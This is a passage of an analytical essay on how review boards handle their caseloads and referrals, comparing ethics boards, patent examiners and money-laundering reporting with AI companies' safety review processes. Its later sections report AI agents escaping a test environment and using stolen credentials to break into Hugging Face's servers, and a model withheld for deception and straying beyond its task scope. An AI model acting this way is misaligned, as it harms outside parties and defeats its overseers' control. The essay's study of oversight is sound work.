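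The clearest case of someone going ahead without the board comes from the US military. While the ethics review of a study on devices that monitor fatigue in helicopter pilots dragged on, a commander decided to use the devices anyway. Michael Freed, a psychologist and the lead author of *IRB and Research Regulatory Delays Within the Military Health System* (2016), explained in IRB Advisor's *Military IRBs May Err on the Side of Bureaucracy* (2017) that military leaders didn't have to follow the IRB's rules to use the device in the field. The engineers who relabel a triage tool as a scheduling aid rely on a similar gap between the rules for research and the rules for equipment.

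Freed presumed that other controls applied to the commander's decision but couldn't describe them. Freed and colleagues warn that well-intentioned leaders who bypass research expose service members to interventions that nobody has properly tested. Freed's group consists of military-funded researchers, government officials and specialists in protecting research subjects. They chose two cases to illustrate their argument, so the example shows that bypassing happens but not how often.

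Tsan's findings at the VA count against a strong link between delay and avoidance. If long reviews were the main reason people skipped approval, exempting so many more studies should have reduced unapproved research, but it didn't. But the auditors didn't measure waiting times, and the VA's second committee may have delayed exempt studies.

### What the delay costs

Delay costs money because staff draw their salaries while a study waits. Delays in gaining approvals, together with disputes over who would pay for what, made SAFER 2 start a year late and raised its cost from £1.2 million to about £1.7 million. In Australia, getting approvals took an estimated 38% (A$348,000) of the budget of a national study of hand hygiene in hospitals. About a quarter of the staff time spent on approvals went to the original ethics application and the rest to repeat applications to other bodies. One of these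 bodies asked for more than 7,000 printed pages although it knew that another committee had already approved the study. *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* reports that approvals took only 2% of the budget of a second study by the same team, so the 38% figure isn't typical even of that team's work.

Simon Whitney, a doctor, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, tried to count the lives that delay costs. Their example was ISIS-2, a large trial in the 1980s of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attack patients. British doctors could enrol a patient after merely mentioning the trial, but American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled 6,000 patients and the United States 400. Whitney and Schneider multiplied four numbers:

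- 19,633 Americans a month who had heart attacks and could have received the treatment
- a 5.6-percentage-point reduction in deaths among those treated
- an 8-month delay
- a 75-point rise in the share of eligible patients who got the treatment after the trial

The result is about 6,500 deaths. The 8-month figure is the least certain of the four numbers, because it assumes that without the form the United States would have enrolled as many patients as Britain. The British trial leaders preferred 6 months, which gives about 4,900 deaths. Whitney and Schneider also calculated that if American doctors had enrolled patients at the British rate per head of population, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, which gives more than 16,000 deaths.

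The delay in ISIS-2 came from consent rules that slowed recruitment after the trial had started, not from cases waiting for reviewers, so it doesn't show how much harm a slow board causes. Hunter objects that most people would now consider some substantial form of consent ethically required, whether or not a regulator imposed it. Hunter also points out that Whitney and Schneider chose an unusually successful trial, and that delaying a trial of a useless treatment causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider had acknowledged that few trials are like ISIS-2.

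Hunter's main objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so they complete about as much research overall. That is a good reason to think delay doesn't greatly reduce the number of trials completed each year. But delay still harms patients, because every trial can finish late even if the number completed each year stays the same. If each successful trial finishes 77 days later than it could have, the people who needed the treatment in those 77 days go without it.

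An Australian estimate of deaths from delayed cancer research comes closer to measuring the effect of a board. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by slightly more than 1% a year, which was counted as 360 lives. Ethics review of one trial had taken about two months, a sixth of a year, so the estimate was a sixth of 360, or 60 deaths a year. This assumes that all of the improvement came from research that Australian boards had delayed, although much of it surely came from research abroad, earlier diagnosis or less smoking.

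The evidence for the larger claims is weaker. Whitney wrote in 2012 that the ISIS-2 calculation had confirmed the loss of thousands of lives. Astral Codex Ten, reviewing Whitney's later book, estimates that the stricter system that began in the 1990s causes tens of thousands of deaths a decade and prevents a single-digit number. The estimate of deaths prevented has little support, because nobody has a reliable count of them.

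Researchers still disagree about whether boards delay clinical trials. In *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, Pearce (2026) replies to Min-Fu Tsan, who had argued that there was no evidence of such delay. Tsan had also argued that a newer federal rule requiring a single board for most federally funded multi-site studies had resolved any earlier delay. Pearce cites a multi-site study in which the central board's approval came a median of 216 days after the first planning call, and a stroke trial in which sites took a median of 784 days to open after the first submission to a regulator. Both figures show slow trials, but they include steps other than ethics review, such as preparing the application and waiting for drug regulators. Pearce argues only that boards are one documented cause among several. The VA and Dutch records support that claim, since they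 count the days from submission and still show waits of several months.

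## What a heavy caseload does to the quality of review

Reviewers with too many cases can keep the queue from growing by spending less time on each one. The harm then shows up only in the problems they miss, not in waiting times. Over-referral also adds mostly harmless cases, so dangerous ones make up a smaller share of what reviewers see, and reviewers may become less likely to recognise them.

### Ten dangerous cases in a thousand

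Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and its safety board has 600 hours to review them. Under a narrow referral rule, engineers send 100 changes, including 9 of the dangerous ones. If they refer defensively, they send 600 changes, including all 10 dangerous ones. All the figures in this example, including the detection rates below, are invented.

| | Narrow rule | Defensive referral |
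|---|---|---|
| Cases referred | 100 | 600 |
| Dangerous cases among them | 9 | 10 |
| Share of referred cases that are dangerous | 9% | 1.7% |
| Hours per case | 6 | 1 |
| Chance of detecting a dangerous case | 90% | 50% |
| Dangerous cases caught | 8.1 | 5 |

Defensive referral sends the board every dangerous change, but the board catches three fewer of them than under the narrow rule. The result reverses if a one-hour review catches more than 81% of dangerous changes, because 81% of 10 equals 90% of 9. It also reverses if the six-hour review is less thorough than the table assumes. If it catches only 55%, the board catches 4.95 dangerous changes under the narrow rule and 5 under defensive referral.

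The outcome therefore depends on how much the extra five hours add, which varies with the type of danger. A reviewer can probably see within an hour that a medical product has no plan for a nurse to check its decisions. But someone has to design and run a test to discover that an appointment tool ranks patients lower if they write in poor English.

The narrow rule also relies on engineers to pick the right cases. If their 100 referrals included only 5 of the 10 dangerous changes, the board would catch 4.5 of them, fewer than under defensive referral. The narrow rule catches more only if engineers refer at least 6 of the 10.

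### Patent examiners with less time

The US Patent Office offers an unusually good test of what happens when reviewers have less time. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

The office allots each examiner hours per application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by 10% to 15%. For applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14.

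Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used records of 1.4 million applications to follow examiners through these promotions. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so the results don't simply reflect lenient examiners being promoted more often. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners shouldn't have received easier ones.

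As an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Examiners with less time also searched less prior art and made fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long because they require piecing together several earlier sources. Owners renewed the additional patents less often, and later patents cited them less, which suggests that many were poor. But Frakes and Wasserman could not directly tell which patents were invalid, so they assumed that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

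Examiners promoted to the top grades might also become more lenient because they can sign off decisions without a more senior colleague checking them. However, grant rates also rose after promotions at lower grades, where supervision stayed the same. Pay rises within a grade, which don't change the allotted hours, brought no similar increase.

A safety board that approves a product unless a reviewer finds a problem could make the same mistake. If the team had to prove the product was safe, a hurried reviewer might instead refuse it or send it back for more tests. This rule would protect users better, but the returned cases would lengthen the queue.

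### Searching for something rare

More reviewers would give each case more time, but the share of dangerous cases would stay the same. With 3,600 hours, the board in the example could spend six hours on each of 600 cases, and still only one case in 60 would be dangerous. Psychologists have studied how such rarity affects people who search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. In an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

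People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Suppose a reviewer scores each case for how worrying it looks and objects to any case above a cut-off. At one cut-off, the reviewer catches 84% of dangerous cases and wrongly objects to 16% of harmless ones. At a higher cut-off, with the same skill, the reviewer catches 69% and wrongly objects to 7%. Among 600 cases with 10 dangerous ones, raising the cut-off means missing 1.5 more dangerous cases on average and making over 50 fewer needless objections. That may be sensible if the harm from a missed case is minor, but not if it is catastrophic.

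Experiments mostly find that people raise the cut-off for reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was not detectably smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than among novices. The true effect is probably smaller than the average suggests, because small studies reported the largest effects. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

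The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that only about 1% of the radiologists' cases did. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing that they were in a study, and missed 12%. They took about three hours, or under two minutes per mammogram, so extra reading time is unlikely to explain the improvement.

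Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory and the clinic differed in other ways. Radiologists in the laboratory could raise a false alarm without sending a real woman for more tests, which might have encouraged them to report more. They did raise more false alarms there (27% compared with 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Rarity may matter less for a safety board than these figures suggest. In every comparison Caruso and colleagues included, roughly half of the images in one condition contained a target. In the example, defensive referral cuts the share of dangerous cases from 9% to 1.7%, and the experiments don't measure the effect of a drop in that range. Caruso and colleagues did find that a smaller drop in prevalence went with a smaller shift.

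People shifted further towards "absent" when they learned after every image whether they had been right. Safety reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback, which should weaken the effect. In some tasks where people judge items one at a time without feedback, they drift in the opposite direction and start counting milder examples as targets as real ones become scarce. Reviewing a product involves both searching for hidden flaws and judging whether visible ones are serious, so a board swamped with harmless cases might miss hidden dangers and also begin to object to trivial defects.

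Inattention is another possible explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter sessions or more varied work would help reviewers more than being told to be more suspicious.

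### Reports that no longer identify anything

When engineers refer only the changes that worry them, a referral is also evidence that someone close to the work saw something odd. Once they refer nearly everything, the board can't tell which changes worried anyone. Heavy fines make reports less informative for the same reason in Takáts's model of money-laundering enforcement.

In the model, a bank checks a transfer and either sees a warning sign or doesn't. Honest transfers sometimes trigger the sign and criminal ones sometimes don't. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed one, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. It fines banks for failing to report laundering, but never for reporting an honest customer.

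Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 transfers are money laundering, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of those and 10% of honest transfers. A bank that reports only transfers with the sign files 108 reports, 9 of them about laundering. A reported transfer has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and an unreported one has a chance of about 0.1%. If the bank reports all 1,000, a reported transfer has a 1% chance, the same as any transfer, so the reports don't help the government find the laundering.

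The size of the fine determines which of these the bank does. Reporting a transfer without the sign is worthwhile for the bank when

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

The bank's reporting threshold works like the engineer's referral threshold. If the government discovers 10% of unreported laundering, and checking a transfer and filing a report each cost the bank 1 unit, the bank starts reporting everything once the fine passes about 8,900. Below about 1,200, it doesn't check transfers at all. Only fines between these amounts produce useful reports. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions increase at first, then fall back to their original level when the bank reports everything. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the Laffer curve, on which very high tax rates bring in less revenue.

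Takáts also concludes from the model that fines should go down as laundering becomes more harmful. The government then has reason to investigate more transfers, including unreported ones. If it discovered 20% of unreported laundering instead of 10%, the fine at which the bank reports everything would halve to about 4,500. Takáts adds that the increases in fines after the attacks of September 2001 may have been a mistake.

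American records from the period fit the model. Fines rose, and the annual number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of 20,381 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by 44,531 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The federal agency that collects the reports complained of "defensive filing" by institutions that reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious.

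This is weak evidence of cause, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001 and nobody can measure the amount of laundering precisely. The Italian inspections described earlier also produced more reports without lowering their quality, so heavier enforcement doesn't always have this effect.

Engineers can tell a safety board more than the bank in Takáts's model can tell the government. If the referral form asks what worried them, and how much, the board can distinguish an alarming case from a routine one even in a large pile. But engineers who refer a case to protect themselves have little reason to write "I think this is fine", since that would look bad after an accident. If most referrers hedge this way, the board will learn no more from the form than the government learns from the bank's report.

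### Overloaded ethics boards

The US inspector general who warned in 1998 that IRBs were in jeopardy also reported that the overloaded boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". At the six academic health centres that the inspector general's staff visited, the number of new studies had risen by an average of 42% in five years, and some boards reviewed more than 2,000 a year. Many boards had no more staff than before.

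The centres' latest meetings had typically lasted about two and a half hours. The average agenda contained:

- 18 new studies
- 9 expedited reviews
- 43 changes to studies
- 21 reports of adverse events, meaning medical problems among research subjects

If members had divided the time equally, each item would have received about 100 seconds. Even if they had discussed only the new studies, they would have had just over eight minutes for each. The members assigned to a study usually read it beforehand, so the total review took longer. But at some boards, the others discussed a study little or not at all unless an assigned reviewer raised a concern. The Common Rule requires a board to find that a study meets its criteria before approving it, but in practice these boards approved studies unless someone objected, much as patent examiners do.

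The boards neglected ongoing studies the most. At one meeting, members approved several annual reviews and changes in the last 15 minutes. A member of another board described checking the summaries for patient deaths during the meeting and generally raising no questions if there were none.

Adverse-event reports were a clear example of dilution, because a large pile of them could easily hide the few that mattered. One board received about 200 a month from trials at many hospitals, and another received several boxes within a few weeks. Sponsors sent them without enough context for the board to interpret them. A board that learns of a rash at a distant hospital can't tell whether the drug caused it without knowing how many people took the drug and how many had rashes on a placebo.

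The inspector general did not claim that subjects were suffering widespread harm. The staff interviewed officials and attended meetings, but they didn't audit the boards or check whether particular decisions were wrong. The death in the Hopkins asthma study comes closer to linking overload with injury, but the study's investigators had missed the published evidence of danger too, so a board with more time might not have found it.

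### Measuring the quality of an ethics board

No good study links an IRB's caseload to harm to research subjects. Such a study would need reliable figures for both, and neither exists.

GAO found serious errors in the federal registry's counts of the studies each board reviews. Ninety-six organisations, with 301 boards in total, had given identical figures for each of their boards. One organisation had added up the studies at its eight boards and entered the total for every one of them, so the registry showed eight times the real number. Officials at other boards admitted that their figures were out of date.

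Harm is harder still to attribute to a board, because a subject's safety also depends on the investigator, the sponsor, the hospital and its staff. GAO found no agreement on how much IRB review contributes. The type of research matters too, since a board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews questionnaires, however careful it is. When federal officials revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of adverse events, which might have allowed comparisons between boards. They dropped it after many people doubted that such varied reports would support general conclusions.

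Officials and researchers have mostly measured what is easy to count. According to an AAHRPP article, people have usually judged IRB quality by cost and turnaround time. A board that reviews studies hastily would do well on both measures. The Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO) has proposed broader goals, including protecting participants, treating people fairly and earning public trust, but these are much harder to measure.

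The VA has tried to measure compliance. In *Assessing the Quality of Human Research Protection Programs*, Tsan, Smith and Gao presented 16 quality indicators for its hospitals and acknowledged that no data showed that recent reforms had made research safer. Nguyen, Brooks and Tsan (2014), in *Human Research Protection Programs at the Department of Veterans Affairs*, later compared hospitals of different sizes on 23 measures. They found significant differences on 12:

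| Size of research programme | Measures on which it did best | Measures on which it did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Small (fewer than 50 active studies) | 5 | 4 |
| Medium (50 to 200) | 7 | 2 |
| Large (more than 200) | 0 | 6 |

This is about as close as the research comes to comparing caseload with quality, and it fits the idea that busy boards do worse. But a large programme may have more reviewers as well as more studies, so its size doesn't show how much time each study gets. Large programmes may also run riskier and more complicated research, which gives them more chances to break a rule.

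GAO listed other ways to assess boards, including surveys of research subjects, audits by members of other boards, and mock studies with known ethical flaws. It had already tried something like the last of these, and reported in 2009 that one of three independent IRBs had approved a study of a medical device that GAO had invented. That board later closed. Three boards are too few to show how often reviewers miss a serious flaw, but a mock study has a known right answer, which ordinary studies lack. In response to GAO's 2023 recommendations, HHS has held a public webinar on measuring boards' effectiveness.

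### When more cases make for better review

Reviewers need enough cases to become good at the job. In the patent study, examiners who stayed at the same grade eventually granted a smaller share of applications. Those who had spent at least nine years at GS-14 had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than in their first year there. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners learn to construct better grounds for rejection as they gain experience, and that each cut in their review time interrupts this learning.

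A board can also have too little work. In a separate report on IRBs with few studies, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that many had less than one full-time employee for administration, and worried that this weakened the protection of subjects. VA committees that oversee animal research show a similar pattern. *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews* reports that committees in small programmes let 5.98% of their continuing reviews lapse, compared with 3.08% in large ones, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

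A heavy caseload should also make decisions more consistent. The 68 hospitals that received the same nursing study classified it without seeing one another's decisions, and they reached conflicting answers. A single board would have needed to decide only once. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* proposes a similar arrangement, partly because local board members were spending more and more time on duplicated work that added little to patients' safety.

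These benefits support giving a few reviewers many similar cases more than they support over-referral. A company can build expertise by sending all its medical products to the same three people, without referring more harmless cases. Reviewers do learn something about normal products from extra harmless cases, but probably less and less after the first few dozen.

A stronger reason to refer widely is that an outsider can catch mistakes local staff make, as the VA auditors did when they found studies wrongly classed as exempt. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. All six later readers found 7 of these, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. Even a hurried reviewer can add something. If a team finds 60% of dangerous flaws and a one-hour review catches half of the rest, together they find 80%.

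That calculation assumes that the team checks its product as carefully as it would without a board. Engineers who refer everything may come to rely on the board to find flaws and do less testing themselves. If the team's checks found only 20% of the flaws and the board still caught half of the rest, together they would find 60%, the same share the careful team found alone.

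## How AI review boards receive their cases

University ethics boards work under public federal rules, but AI companies mostly write their own referral rules, so outsiders know only what the companies choose to publish. Microsoft has released useful figures on its caseload, while OpenAI has explained more fully who makes the final decision.

### What Microsoft's staff must refer

Microsoft employees must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI when they work on a sensitive use, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). In its 2026 report, Microsoft gives three criteria. A product qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could:

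- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alarm might if it failed
- undermine someone's human rights, as cameras with image recognition might if they restricted people's right to assemble in public

The hypothetical appointment tool clearly affects access to healthcare, so its engineers would have to notify the office no matter how small they thought the risk was.

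Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has received over 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026, about twice the annual average for earlier years. Fear of blame could explain some of the growth, but so could changes in what Microsoft sells. More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents or other software that acts with some autonomy. Judging whether staff refer too much would require knowing how many submitted products didn't meet the criteria and how many products that met them were never submitted.

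Staff who build custom systems for particular customers submitted nearly 30% of the cases, or roughly 130. About 27 of these were for healthcare or life sciences and 13 for financial services. In the threshold model, these staff have mixed incentives. They have usually promised a customer a delivery date, so a delay is a serious problem for them. But if something goes wrong, the customer knows exactly whom to blame, so a referral also protects them more. The figures can't show which effect is stronger.

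Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same year, using a different intake process. Staff answer a few factual questions, and their answers determine which requirements apply. This leaves less room for defensive referral, although the team that wants to launch still supplies the answers.

A product's risk label also affects who tests it. Under the process Microsoft described in 2025, the AI Red Team attacks products designated as high risk, while developers generally test the others themselves. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, or about one for every 25 generative AI reviews in a year. One operation might cover several products, and most minor features probably don't need one. But a small expert team is likely to develop a queue, which gives developers with a deadline a reason to prefer a lower label.

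Microsoft reports the number of cases in these reviews but not the number of reviewers or the waiting times, so outsiders can't calculate utilisation. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* cites a survey in which more than 75% of people who used responsible AI tools to manage risk said the tools had helped with matters such as privacy and trust. But Microsoft sells such tools, and customer satisfaction doesn't show how long a case waits or whether it needed review.

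### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership on whether a model could cause severe harm and whether its safeguards are good enough. Its rules are in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the company's newest systems, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

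The framework tracks three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The group's cases include:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to the public
- any AI agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it
- any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it, if the change makes earlier assessments out of date
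- updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected

New frontier models go to the group automatically. For other cases, someone has to notice that a change is significant or that a model has improved unexpectedly, and that person may be working towards a launch date. The group decides doubtful cases itself, but only if someone reports them.

For each covered model, staff run automated tests and send the group the results in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper research. A model that reaches the "High" level, meaning it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, must have adequate safeguards before release. Staff describe these safeguards in a second report, which covers how the harm could happen and how well each safeguard works. The group can then recommend release, request more tests, or recommend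 stronger safeguards or different conditions.

OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair. Leadership can also act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The company's board can reverse a decision. Around the time of the framework's last revision, Obsolete quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", but the group's role is still advisory.

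A slow IRB holds up a study because nobody else can approve it, but if OpenAI's group is slow, leadership can either wait or launch without its full advice. Too much work for the group might therefore lead to thinner review instead of longer waits, and counting days in the queue would not reveal the problem.

The framework doesn't say how quickly the group must respond, even on the "fast track" it allows for a severe risk that develops rapidly. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document doesn't set a deadline for the group either. It does set other deadlines, such as publishing material changes to the document within 30 days and deciding every six months whether to update the reports on OpenAI's most capable models.

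OpenAI employees can report possible violations of the *Preparedness Framework* or problems with how the company applies it. They can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations, but it sets no deadline and doesn't promise to delay a launch in the meantime.

OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even though it had no direct evidence that they had. This resembles a low referral threshold, but it is easier to justify than one for ordinary products because OpenAI has few frontier models to classify, and the harms it has in mind include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses.

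The group depends on other staff to find the dangers it judges. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. Constantin argues that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more. Jain may have one, but a tester who finds a problem spanning two subjects could still be unsure which team should refer it to the group.

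### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic organises much of its oversight around Risk Reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models and explains its decisions to continue developing and releasing them. The current rules are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the company's directors. Under a change Anthropic made in April, the Trust can also request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

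GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board of directors and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic continues with a model partly because competitors' models already create similar dangers, so that its own adds little. This takes discretion away from the launch team where it may be most tempted to misuse it, since a team with a deadline can easily convince itself that a rival's product is just as dangerous. OpenAI has a similar rule that lets it relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

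Google DeepMind has become more specific about who decides. In February, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that an "appropriate corporate governance body", which it didn't name, would have to approve the safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities before general release. A safety case is a checkable argument that the developers have reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In September, an update from Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

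According to Google (2026), the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Applications go through Google's launch software, central expert reviews, and several forums for particular kinds of application. A separate council of senior managers and members of the parent company's board deals with artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people across most kinds of work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment of the April 2026 version, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

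### What launch pressure does to review

In 2024, the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board that the two companies ran jointly. The allegation came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied it but later confirmed that the tests had gone ahead without the board's review. Such a board needs some way to learn about launches that nobody refers to it.

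Launch teams can also leave the reviewers too little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check some new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. But automated tests mainly find problems that someone has already thought to test for.

For frontier models, the time between testing and launch probably limits review more than the number of cases does. An advisory group that received ten cases a year and spent two weeks on each would be busy for 20 weeks, or about 40% of the year. But if staff finished testing a model on Monday and the launch was on Friday, halving the number of cases would not give the group more time to review that model.

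A single model can also take a lot of work to assess. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which covers qualitatively new threats. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

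Launch pressure does not always lead to a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Jain said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, also reports that the model strayed outside the scope of its tasks.

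Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. The threshold model supports part of this argument. The company in the earlier example should refer any change with more than a 0.25% chance of causing a loss of 5,000. If nine-tenths of that loss falls on outsiders and the company ignores their share, its threshold rises to 2.5%. The engineer who refers far more changes than the company wants may then be closer to what the public would want. This matters most for frontier models, because so much of the possible harm would fall on people with no connection to the company.

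Staff can also fail to use a safeguard because they underestimate the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

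In the threshold model, people act on their own estimate of the probability of harm, so a heavier penalty helps with this kind of error only if it makes them check that estimate. OpenAI instead removed the choice and now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Constantin reports that this uses about 20% more computing power. The company uses the extra computing power on harmless training runs too, much as a hospital might scan every patient with a certain symptom.

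### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and didn't explain the violations in more detail.

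The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the AI-testing nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

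The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, other employees may now think raising a concern is riskier, which would increase the personal cost of a referral in the threshold model. Suppose the engineer with no deadline would lose 10,000 units if dismissed, and now sees a 0.2% chance that a disputed referral will lead to dismissal. The expected cost of referring rises from 1 unit to 21, which raises the engineer's threshold from 0.05% to 1.05%, about the same as for the colleague who faces a launch.

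The actual effect could be much smaller. The dispute was about sharing information outside the company, which is riskier for an engineer than sending a form to an internal board. Employees who know more than the public about what happened may also think that the researchers broke a clear rule, in which case they have little reason to refer fewer cases. No published figures show whether OpenAI's staff raised fewer concerns afterwards.

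In November, OpenAI began letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, holding discussions with employees and publishing results. Clear protocols could make it less risky for employees to talk to assessors, because employees who followed them could later cite them in their defense.

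### Government review before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

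Withdrawing a model for 19 days is expensive, and other developers will have noticed. To avoid the same outcome, they have a reason to offer the government every model for review, including minor updates that hardly need it, much as banks in Takáts's model report ordinary transfers to avoid a fine. A developer could also avoid review by calling a new model an update. No public data show whether developers have done either.

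The capacity of the government's reviewers is also hard to judge. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. By Little's law, if developers submitted 24 models a year and each stayed with the government for the full 30 days, reviewers would have about two models at a time. If developers also submitted 100 minor updates on the same terms, reviewers would have about ten at a time, and much less time for each unless the government hired more people.

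Some government testing relies on agreements with individual companies. Microsoft has one with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and another with the UK's AI Security Institute. The agreements let outside national security experts examine Microsoft's models and try to get around their safeguards. The experts' findings help Microsoft improve the safeguards, whereas the Commerce Department's action forced a company to withdraw its products.

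### Where the comparison with IRBs and medicine fails

The most important difference is that an IRB can veto a study, whereas OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Leadership also appoints the group's members, which could make them reluctant to object to its launches. The evidence on how long IRBs delay research therefore applies best to AI boards whose approval a team needs.

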